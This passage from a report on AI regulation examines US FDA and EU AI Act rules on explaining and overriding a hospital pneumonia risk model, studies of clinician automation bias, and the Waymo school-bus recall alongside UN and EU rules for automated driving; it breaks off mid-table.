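Laws on medical software and personal data in the United States and the European Union may limit how a hospital can use and edit the pneumonia model. These laws affect what doctors and patients can find out about a score, who can overrule it and who can change the formula. Both legal systems call for explanations in some circumstances, but neither requires a decision process that a person can read from start to finish.

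### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including a lot of medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version containing a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, but its four criteria come from the statute. To qualify, software must meet all of them:

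1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
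4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they decide about a patient.

If medical software fails a criterion for this exemption, FDA regulates it as a device, and the manufacturer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. A company can therefore still sell a model that doesn't let doctors review the basis for its advice, but the exemption won't cover it.

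For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends giving the professional four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including their general approach, their data and the results of clinical studies
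- the relevant facts about the patient in question, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

A readable formula provides only some of this. A doctor who had the whole pneumonia formula still wouldn't know which hospitals the training records came from, or how well the model predicts deaths among patients like their own. The guidance says that this account "could include" the algorithm's logic, and that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied that logic to their patient. It also lists AI techniques among the approaches a developer might summarise, so it doesn't automatically exclude opaque models. However, the law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not directly explained how AI products can meet the criteria.

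Extra documentation doesn't help if the decision is urgent. FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. The previous guidance, from 2022, excluded urgent software under the third criterion. The new position is easier to defend, since the software still gives advice and the problem is the lack of time to check it. According to Covington, the practical effect is the same as before, and FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

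### The pneumonia model under the four criteria

The pneumonia model meets the first criterion as long as its blood pressure input is a single reading. The FDA treats a single reading as medical information, but it treats a series of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Connecting the model to a bedside monitor would therefore make it a device. It would also become a device if it analysed the patient's chest x-ray.

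It passes the second criterion easily, because age, a recorded asthma diagnosis and a blood pressure result are all ordinary medical information.

The third criterion depends on how the program presents its output. A program that shows the score beside several options, such as a hospital bed or treatment at home with a nurse's visit, supports the doctor's judgement. A program that discharges the patient unless someone objects replaces that judgement, so it fails the criterion. A program that simply recommends "send home" falls in between. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It would be hard to argue that only one option is appropriate for a patient with a score of 0.24, just below the threshold.

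The hospital could meet most of the fourth criterion by publishing the formula, describing the records behind it and reporting how well it performed. The rest depends on whether the model's use is time-critical. It probably is in an emergency department with patients waiting, but it might not be on a ward where doctors plan discharges a day ahead. The same readable formula might therefore be a regulated device in one department and exempt software in the other.

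FDA's own examples follow a similar pattern:

| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, based on practice guidelines | Exempt | It shows how the patient matches the guidelines and flags missing inputs |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's records | Device | It doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, its data or the variables behind the advice |
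| Ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies | Device | Doctors can't see the full studies or which of them best match the patient |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision |

The mammogram software fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported a summary of its performance. Doctors don't know how the cases varied by ethnicity, breast density or hospital, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

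An exempt version of the pneumonia model could still contain the asthma term. Doctors would see in the documentation that asthma lowers the score, but FDA would not have reviewed the model before the hospital used it, so doctors would have to catch such faults themselves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has no comparable exemption for reviewable software. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most AI medical devices are in this category, the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class, may fall outside it. The Act can also cover readable systems, since its 2026 list of AI types for outside assessors includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

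The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current text. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and any changes the provider has planned. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the provider of an opaque network could plausibly comply by writing good instructions.

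Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A readable formula helps with some of these capacities more than others:

| Capacity in Article 14 | What a readable pneumonia formula contributes | What the doctor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Shows which three facts count | Accuracy figures for different patients, and records of past decisions |
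| Stay aware of automation bias | Little | Training, and practice with cases the model gets wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Shows how the score of 0.168 arises | The knowledge that it describes patients' risk under past care, not their risk at home |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | May supply a reason | The authority to make the override take effect |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Nothing | A stop procedure, and staff who can decide without the model |

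The EU AI Act doesn't include editing the system in its list of what human overseers must be able to do. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the article doesn't require doctors to record why they overrode a score.

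The Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems "effectively", which could allow a regulator to ask for evidence of results. But Article 14 describes capacities and sets no minimum detection rate. The bail judges described earlier had the authority to override a score they could read, and most of them still made decisions worse. A hospital could give its doctors every capacity Article 14 describes and never find out whether their overrides help patients.

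### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives hospitals and manufacturers more time to prepare for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It postponed those duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Its text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signing to 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the regulation's text.

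AI in medical devices remains high-risk under the EU AI Act, and the duties for it apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, apply from 2 December 2027. Most of the standards for high-risk systems are still missing, and the European Parliament's timeline records only one, on quality management, as finished by October 2026.

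The AI Act's duties for medical devices may change again before they apply. The European Union's regulation requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of these duties it will limit where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to reform device law would go further. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal.

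TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in its press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping assessments, but the warning is consistent with the proposal.

### What a patient can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most medical devices are high-risk for a different reason. In healthcare, the Osborne Clarke text lists these uses:

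- public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services
- risk assessment and pricing in health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients

A patient therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a typical AI diagnosis from an x-ray. The pneumonia model is a borderline case. It may count as emergency triage if an emergency department uses it to decide who gets a bed, but a ward using it to plan discharges would have a good argument that it doesn't. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may be of little use before then.

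Data protection law already gives some patients a stronger claim. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling of 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what that information includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment found that the customer couldn't afford it.

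The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

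This ruling distinguishes an explanation from an inspectable process more clearly than the AI Act does. A hospital that sent a patient the log-odds formula might not have explained anything in the Court's sense. It would do better to write that the patient's age, blood pressure and asthma gave an estimated risk of 16.8%, that the hospital admits patients at 25%, and that the estimate would have been 28.9% without the asthma entry. A patient who has never had asthma would then know what to challenge. The hospital can calculate these figures from the formula in a minute, but the owner of an opaque model could also get them by rerunning the model without the asthma entry.

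The right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not cover a discharge that a doctor has actually decided. But in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. It is less clear how that reasoning applies to a hospital whose own doctors nearly always follow a score.

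### How clinicians respond to biased advice

The US exemption and Article 14 rely on professionals to notice bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help them do so, in a randomised study of 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

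Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas of the chest x-ray that had influenced the AI. Without any AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

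| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. About two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased.

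By the same figures, an AI without heatmaps would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased, since the average gain and loss cancel out at 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With heatmaps, the threshold is about 33%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a hospital should put more effort into finding out how often a model is biased than into designing the heatmap.

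The form of an explanation can also affect how persuasive it is. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to diagnose chest x-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area of the image marked, while others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with past cases, so neither kind of explanation enabled most physicians to reject bad advice.

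Doctors' opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors choose doses for simulated patients with sepsis. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, and adding an explanation made no further difference. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations didn't predict how much the advice influenced them.

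In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Physicians offered error-free advice from a language model averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The trial was small. It also had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering the physicians' scores. This is a reason to doubt that being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is enough to prevent it.

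These results also weaken the reasoning behind the US exemption. FDA is most concerned about automation bias in urgent situations, but the participants in these studies faced no real emergency and still followed bad advice. However, none of the studies gave doctors a short readable formula together with the full documentation that FDA recommends. To test the exemption fairly, a developer could give doctors both, plant errors and measure how many the doctors catch. FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing.

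### Validation and explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that medicine should rely on validation instead of explanations of individual decisions. They object that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's decision, but not which feature in that part mattered. A bright patch over a lung might reflect signs of pneumonia or something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model used the same features a doctor would. The heatmap then makes the doctor more confident without providing any evidence that the diagnosis is right.

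They recommend testing models thoroughly instead, including on patients from other hospitals. They still consider explanation methods useful for auditing a model's general behaviour and finding its faults. Medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism.

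Supporters of interpretable models can accept much of this. Rudin recommends models that need no separate explanation, such as points scores, and objections to heatmaps don't apply to them. Caruana's pneumonia research is the best counterexample to relying on validation alone, since a model with the asthma term would pass a test on new patients who had received the same intensive care. Testing at ten more hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem if all ten treated asthma the same way.

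The comparison with aspirin is therefore weaker than it looks. In a drug trial, researchers give people the drug and observe what happens to them, whereas a test on past records can't show what would happen if doctors acted on the model's predictions. The equivalent for the model is a randomised trial in which some doctors use it and others don't. Such a trial could reveal the harm from the asthma term, but only after doctors using the model had sent some patients with asthma home.

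Validation can also find faults that can't be seen in a model's formula. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it could in principle have been readable, but its coefficients wouldn't have shown how badly it would perform at that hospital.

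A hospital should therefore validate a model before inspecting it, because a model that doesn't predict well isn't worth reading closely. Specialists who know how the patients in the records were treated should then look for terms like the one for asthma before any patient's care depends on the model. Explanations at the bedside have the weakest evidence behind them. They may still help doctors check inputs, but the trials give a hospital no reason to substitute them for validation or inspection by specialists.

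### Changing software that a regulator has assessed

If specialists find a bad term, the hospital may not be able to delete it straight away. The hospital or its supplier can edit the pneumonia model without asking the FDA if the model is exempt from US device law. If it is a cleared device, the manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could easily include an edit that changes who gets a hospital bed.

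Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to obtain approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new submission. The agency's separate guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the pneumonia model |
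|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Recalculate the weights each year from recent patients, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | Which records to use, how to retrain and test the model, which results would block a release, and how to inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, such as a negative asthma term returning, and how the tests would detect it |

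These plans work better for routine retraining than for fixing unexpected faults. FDA wants the changes to be specific enough to test, and a manufacturer can't describe the removal of a faulty term that nobody has noticed yet. The protocol could also block a good edit. If it requires every new version to predict past deaths at least as well as the old one, a version without the asthma term will fail, so the protocol should allow an exception when clinicians can show that the records are distorted.

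The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition in the Osborne Clarke text covers changes that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affect compliance with the Act or alter the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider specified in the original assessment don't count. Whether deleting one term counts would depend on how it affects, for example, the system's accuracy and risks. If a hospital makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the provider's legal duties, so it has a strong reason to send the override log to the manufacturer and ask for a corrected version.

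The transition rules in the European Union's 2026 regulation may discourage some corrections. A model already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The manufacturer of an older model might leave a questionable term in place because a significant redesign would make the whole system subject to the duties.

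Under these rules, doctors can still override the score while the hospital waits for a corrected version of the model. The hospital can also warn its doctors about the asthma term, require a second opinion before any patient with asthma goes home, or stop using the model.

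## Correction and explanation in automated driving

A moving car can't wait for a person to check its decisions, the way a hospital can keep a patient in bed until a doctor has checked the pneumonia score. By the time someone works out whether the car's last decision was right, the car has driven on and any mistake may already be over. People mostly correct driving systems before release, while a car is standing still, or after something has gone wrong.

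### How far a car travels while a person thinks

| Speed | Distance in 1 second | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 42 m | 139 m |
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 50 m | 167 m |
| 110 km/h | 31 m | 92 m | 306 m |

Readable rules are of little use over these distances. The left-turn rule described earlier, which depends on facts such as an obstacle or a solid line on the left, is 56 words long in plain English. At four words a second, a person needs 14 seconds to read it, and a car at 50 km/h covers almost 200 metres in that time. The reader would still have to compare each fact with the road. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead can brake without reading the rule, and somebody else can find out later why the car didn't brake.

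The car is often better placed to act than the person. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², a car stops from 50 km/h in roughly 14 metres. If it keeps its speed and hands control to someone who needs three seconds to understand the scene, it travels three times as far before that person brakes.

Some automated cars rely on a person in the vehicle to take over when the system reaches its limits. That person has to look up, find the hazard and get ready to steer or brake. How long this takes depends on what they were doing, so any fixed time limit will be too short for some people. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the United Nations rules on automated driving to address this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the car would keep control until the handover was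 complete, and the person would have to be in a position to drive and respond appropriately. If time ran out first, the car would have to bring itself to a lower-risk state. These measures do not depend on the person understanding why the system reached its limits.

### When there is time to read

As with emergency braking, people have time to read a planning rule before release and after an incident. Before release, engineers can also test the rule in thousands of simulated journeys and look for conflicts with other rules.

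A driverless car that has stopped because of some doubt gives people a third opportunity, though a shorter one, since other drivers may be queuing behind it. A person elsewhere can then help it in several ways. A British paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

- Remote assistance gives the car information while the system continues to drive.
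- Remote driving puts a distant person in control of the vehicle.
- Remote termination disables the automated features until someone restores them.
- Remote fleet management involves watching the vehicles without driving them.

Remote assistance usually corrects an input or an intermediate step, while remote driving overrides the system and remote termination stops it. A remote driver has to react within the same distances as a driver in the seat. An assistant who answers a question for a stationary car has much more time and needs to know only one or two facts about the scene, so this kind of assistance looks like an ideal setting for human correction.

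### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers had to stop. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that may change.

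Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

The car had correctly stopped, and a human agent's answer set it moving again, so this was in effect a false override. The usual excuses for a bad correction don't apply, because the car was stationary, the weather was clear, and the agent didn't need to understand the software. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. A poor camera view, pressure to answer quickly, or the sight of other cars driving past could each have caused the mistake, and each would call for a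 different remedy.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the agent's error, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions would at least let investigators see which fact the agent got wrong.

A wrong "No" can also do far more harm than a wrong "Yes", because it may send the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" keeps it waiting behind a line on the road. A company could therefore act on a single "Yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "No". If agents wrongly answered "No" for 1% of buses with active signals, 100 cars would drive on in 10,000 such cases. If a second agent made mistakes independently at the same rate, only one car would. But both agents would be looking at the same pictures, so they would often make the same mistake. If the second agent repeated half of the first one's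 errors, 50 cars would still drive on. It might be safer to keep the car still for as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever an agent answers.

### The fault behind the recall

Waymo had already changed its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. On 10 December 2025 it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

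Two parts of Waymo's software combined to cause the problem. One is a set of features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as school buses and public buses, and these had caused no such trouble before. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room.

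An engineer who read only the rule about priority vehicles would probably have approved it, since a car shouldn't block a bus. As in the earlier problem, the rule was readable but its inputs were opaque, though here the inputs had become worse after the rule was already in use. The engineer could have found the fault by asking what happens when the car must both stay still for a bus and get out of the same bus's way. Waymo resolved that conflict by editing the software so that it no longer puts moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with active signals.

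The company took eight weeks to find and correct the fault:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identified the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updated all the affected cars in stages |
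| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to be brought in for repair, because Waymo owns them all and had already updated them. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. A single edit corrected the whole fleet, which remote agents answering one car at a time could not have done. The fault had also affected the whole fleet, which drove about 16 million miles over the eight weeks, based on the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA (2025) estimated when it opened its first investigation that October.

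Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours, which could have protected students in the meantime. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo would not suspend service and believed its update had made the cars safe enough.

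Waymo acted differently in 2026, when it was investigating how its cars behaved around freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA (2026), it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, began updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. A partial stop prevents some journeys, but it removes the pressure to edit the software quickly. The two cases differed partly because Waymo thought it had already fixed the school-bus fault, a belief that became harder to defend as more incidents followed.

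### Whether the update worked

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, up from the 19 it had cited in November. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were using the buses.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the regulator's statement that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the software update. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), but opening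 a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

The word "majority" is also less informative than it seems, because the period after the update was much longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before Waymo finished the update and 60 in the following 50 weeks. Most would have happened after the update, yet the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to 1.2. These figures are invented because NHTSA keeps the real total confidential. A fair comparison would also have to allow for school holidays, the distance driven and how carefully each district checked its bus cameras. Still, the later incidents do show that the update didn't end illegal passing.

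Waymo's edit addressed cars that drove on to avoid blocking a bus. In the January incident, the car drove on after a remote assistance worker wrongly answered that there was no school bus with active signals. If the software accepts such an answer as fact, the car could have passed the bus even though the edited rule worked as Waymo intended. To judge the edit, NHTSA therefore has to sort the later incidents by cause. Incidents that repeat the old fault are evidence against the edit, while those that follow a wrong answer are evidence against remote assistance, although Waymo's engineers chose how much the software relies on that answer. There may also be other faults that nobody has described yet.

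Waymo responds that it has made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim about citations. If correct, this is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and the first known case, in September 2025, didn't result in one. The company's own logs would be better evidence, because they could show how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally.

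### Do regulators demand explainable driving AI?

*Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) says that transport regulators require AI driving software to be explainable. It mentions the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles and ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. None of these supports the claim very well. The relevant right in the data protection regulation covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and a car's decision to pass a bus probably isn't one. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. ISO 26262 comes from an international standards organisation, not a regulator.

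In their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) found that the vehicle regulations they examined didn't directly address explainability. They knew of no explainability standard for automated driving, and they wanted regulators to introduce explainability requirements.

Atakishiyev and colleagues' practical case is better than the legal claim. They imagine a crash at a junction without traffic lights, where an automated car and another vehicle are both turning left and there may be no witnesses. If the automated car had stored each action with a reason and a risk estimate, investigators could see which vehicle had made the wrong move. Engineers could use the same history to improve the software. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the car acted for the reasons it stored.

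Omeiza and colleagues use the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators would want to know whether the car detected her and with what confidence, where it predicted she would go next, which plans it considered, and how it carried out the one it chose. They would also want to know how the company had designed and tested the system. Investigators could answer most of the questions about the crash itself from numbers the car recorded, without an explanation in words.

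The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, made recommendations along these lines in *Law Commissions' consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2019), its response to a government-commissioned review of the law. Omeiza and colleagues quote its advice that decisions by automated systems "must be explainable", and that vehicles should store key data from before, during and after an accident. Despite the word "must", this was one organisation's recommendation, not a legal duty.

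The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) contains expert advice that the company responsible for a vehicle should design it so that someone can explain the key decisions it made before a collision, a near miss or another reportable event, and in limited test scenarios. The paper leaves the degree of explainability to a proposed committee on ethics and safety. The advice is sensible because people would get explanations when they have time to use them, and the car wouldn't have to produce them continuously while driving.

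Advisers and researchers have therefore recommended explainability, but the main international rules require other kinds of evidence.

### What the UN rules ask for

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, on approving vehicles with automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Global technical regulation No. 26 covers the same subject under a separate UN agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group described the drafts of both texts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

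A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. For school buses, the argument might start with the claim that the car stays still while the signals are active. The company would need evidence that the car recognises buses, that no other rule sets it moving too early, and that a wrong answer from a remote agent doesn't either. The August 2025 release would have undermined the second point, so a company keeping its safety case up to date should have repeated the school-bus tests before releasing a new prediction method. A readable rule could serve as evidence, but so could test results.

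The forum's summaries of these rules don't list a general duty to explain individual driving decisions. The closest thing is a proposal from the engineering organisation SAE for the accompanying guidance. If the system is involved in a collision while the manufacturer is testing it for approval, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and provide an explanation. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would also need evidence that it had dealt with the causes. These explanations would come from engineers who had time to investigate. The guidance is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

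In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole job from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper raises concerns that people can see little of how the model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggests first identifying the problems and then considering whether such systems need their own requirements. Since Japan is still raising these questions, the June rules probably did not ban opaque systems or fully settle how to assess them.

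Data recording may matter more to investigators than any explanation duty, but short recordings can miss relevant moments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed in May 2026, that gives an interval for visual images of seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Those fourteen seconds should capture most of a crash, but in a case like the one in Austin, they might miss the moment when the car stopped or sent its question. A recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved nothing in Austin because there was no crash.

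Monitoring has a similar weakness. The European Commission has tested warning measures such as time to collision and distance to the vehicle ahead on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Both were fairly good at separating crashes from normal driving, with AUROCs of 0.832 and 0.883. But both might look normal when a car illegally passes a school bus with nobody in its path. To notice the school-bus fault before anyone was hurt, a company would have to monitor compliance with that rule.

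The UN rules have a more obvious gap for human correction in remote assistance, which the drafting group listed among the items the original versions didn't address, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The British paper on remote support proposes agreeing on definitions first. New requirements might follow, including some for how a car should behave when expected support doesn't arrive. Those would help when an agent never replies, but in Austin the agent did reply, so any future rules also need to cover wrong answers. NHTSA has proposed a chapter on remote assistance in its updated guidance, but the guidance will be voluntary. The public can comment on the topics until 31 July 2027.

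### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

Most of the AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight, including those in Article 14, don't apply directly to the driving system in a car. Annex I divides existing product laws into two sections, and Article 2 excludes AI in Section B products from most of the Act. Motor vehicles are in Section B, along with products such as aircraft. Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to many of them.

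AI that serves as a safety component in a car can count as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, but this classification mainly affects future vehicle law rather than imposing the long list of duties that it does for medical devices. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. A summary that lists self-driving cars as high-risk and then sets out Articles 13 and 14 therefore misleads manufacturers about their obligations.

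*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. The European Commission can add requirements on human oversight or explanations to these rules. The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't help someone injured by a driverless car, because driving a car isn't one of the uses it covers.

### What an investigator can establish

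An investigator may have readable planning rules, data the car recorded, and software-generated explanations, each of which helps answer different questions.

| Material | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
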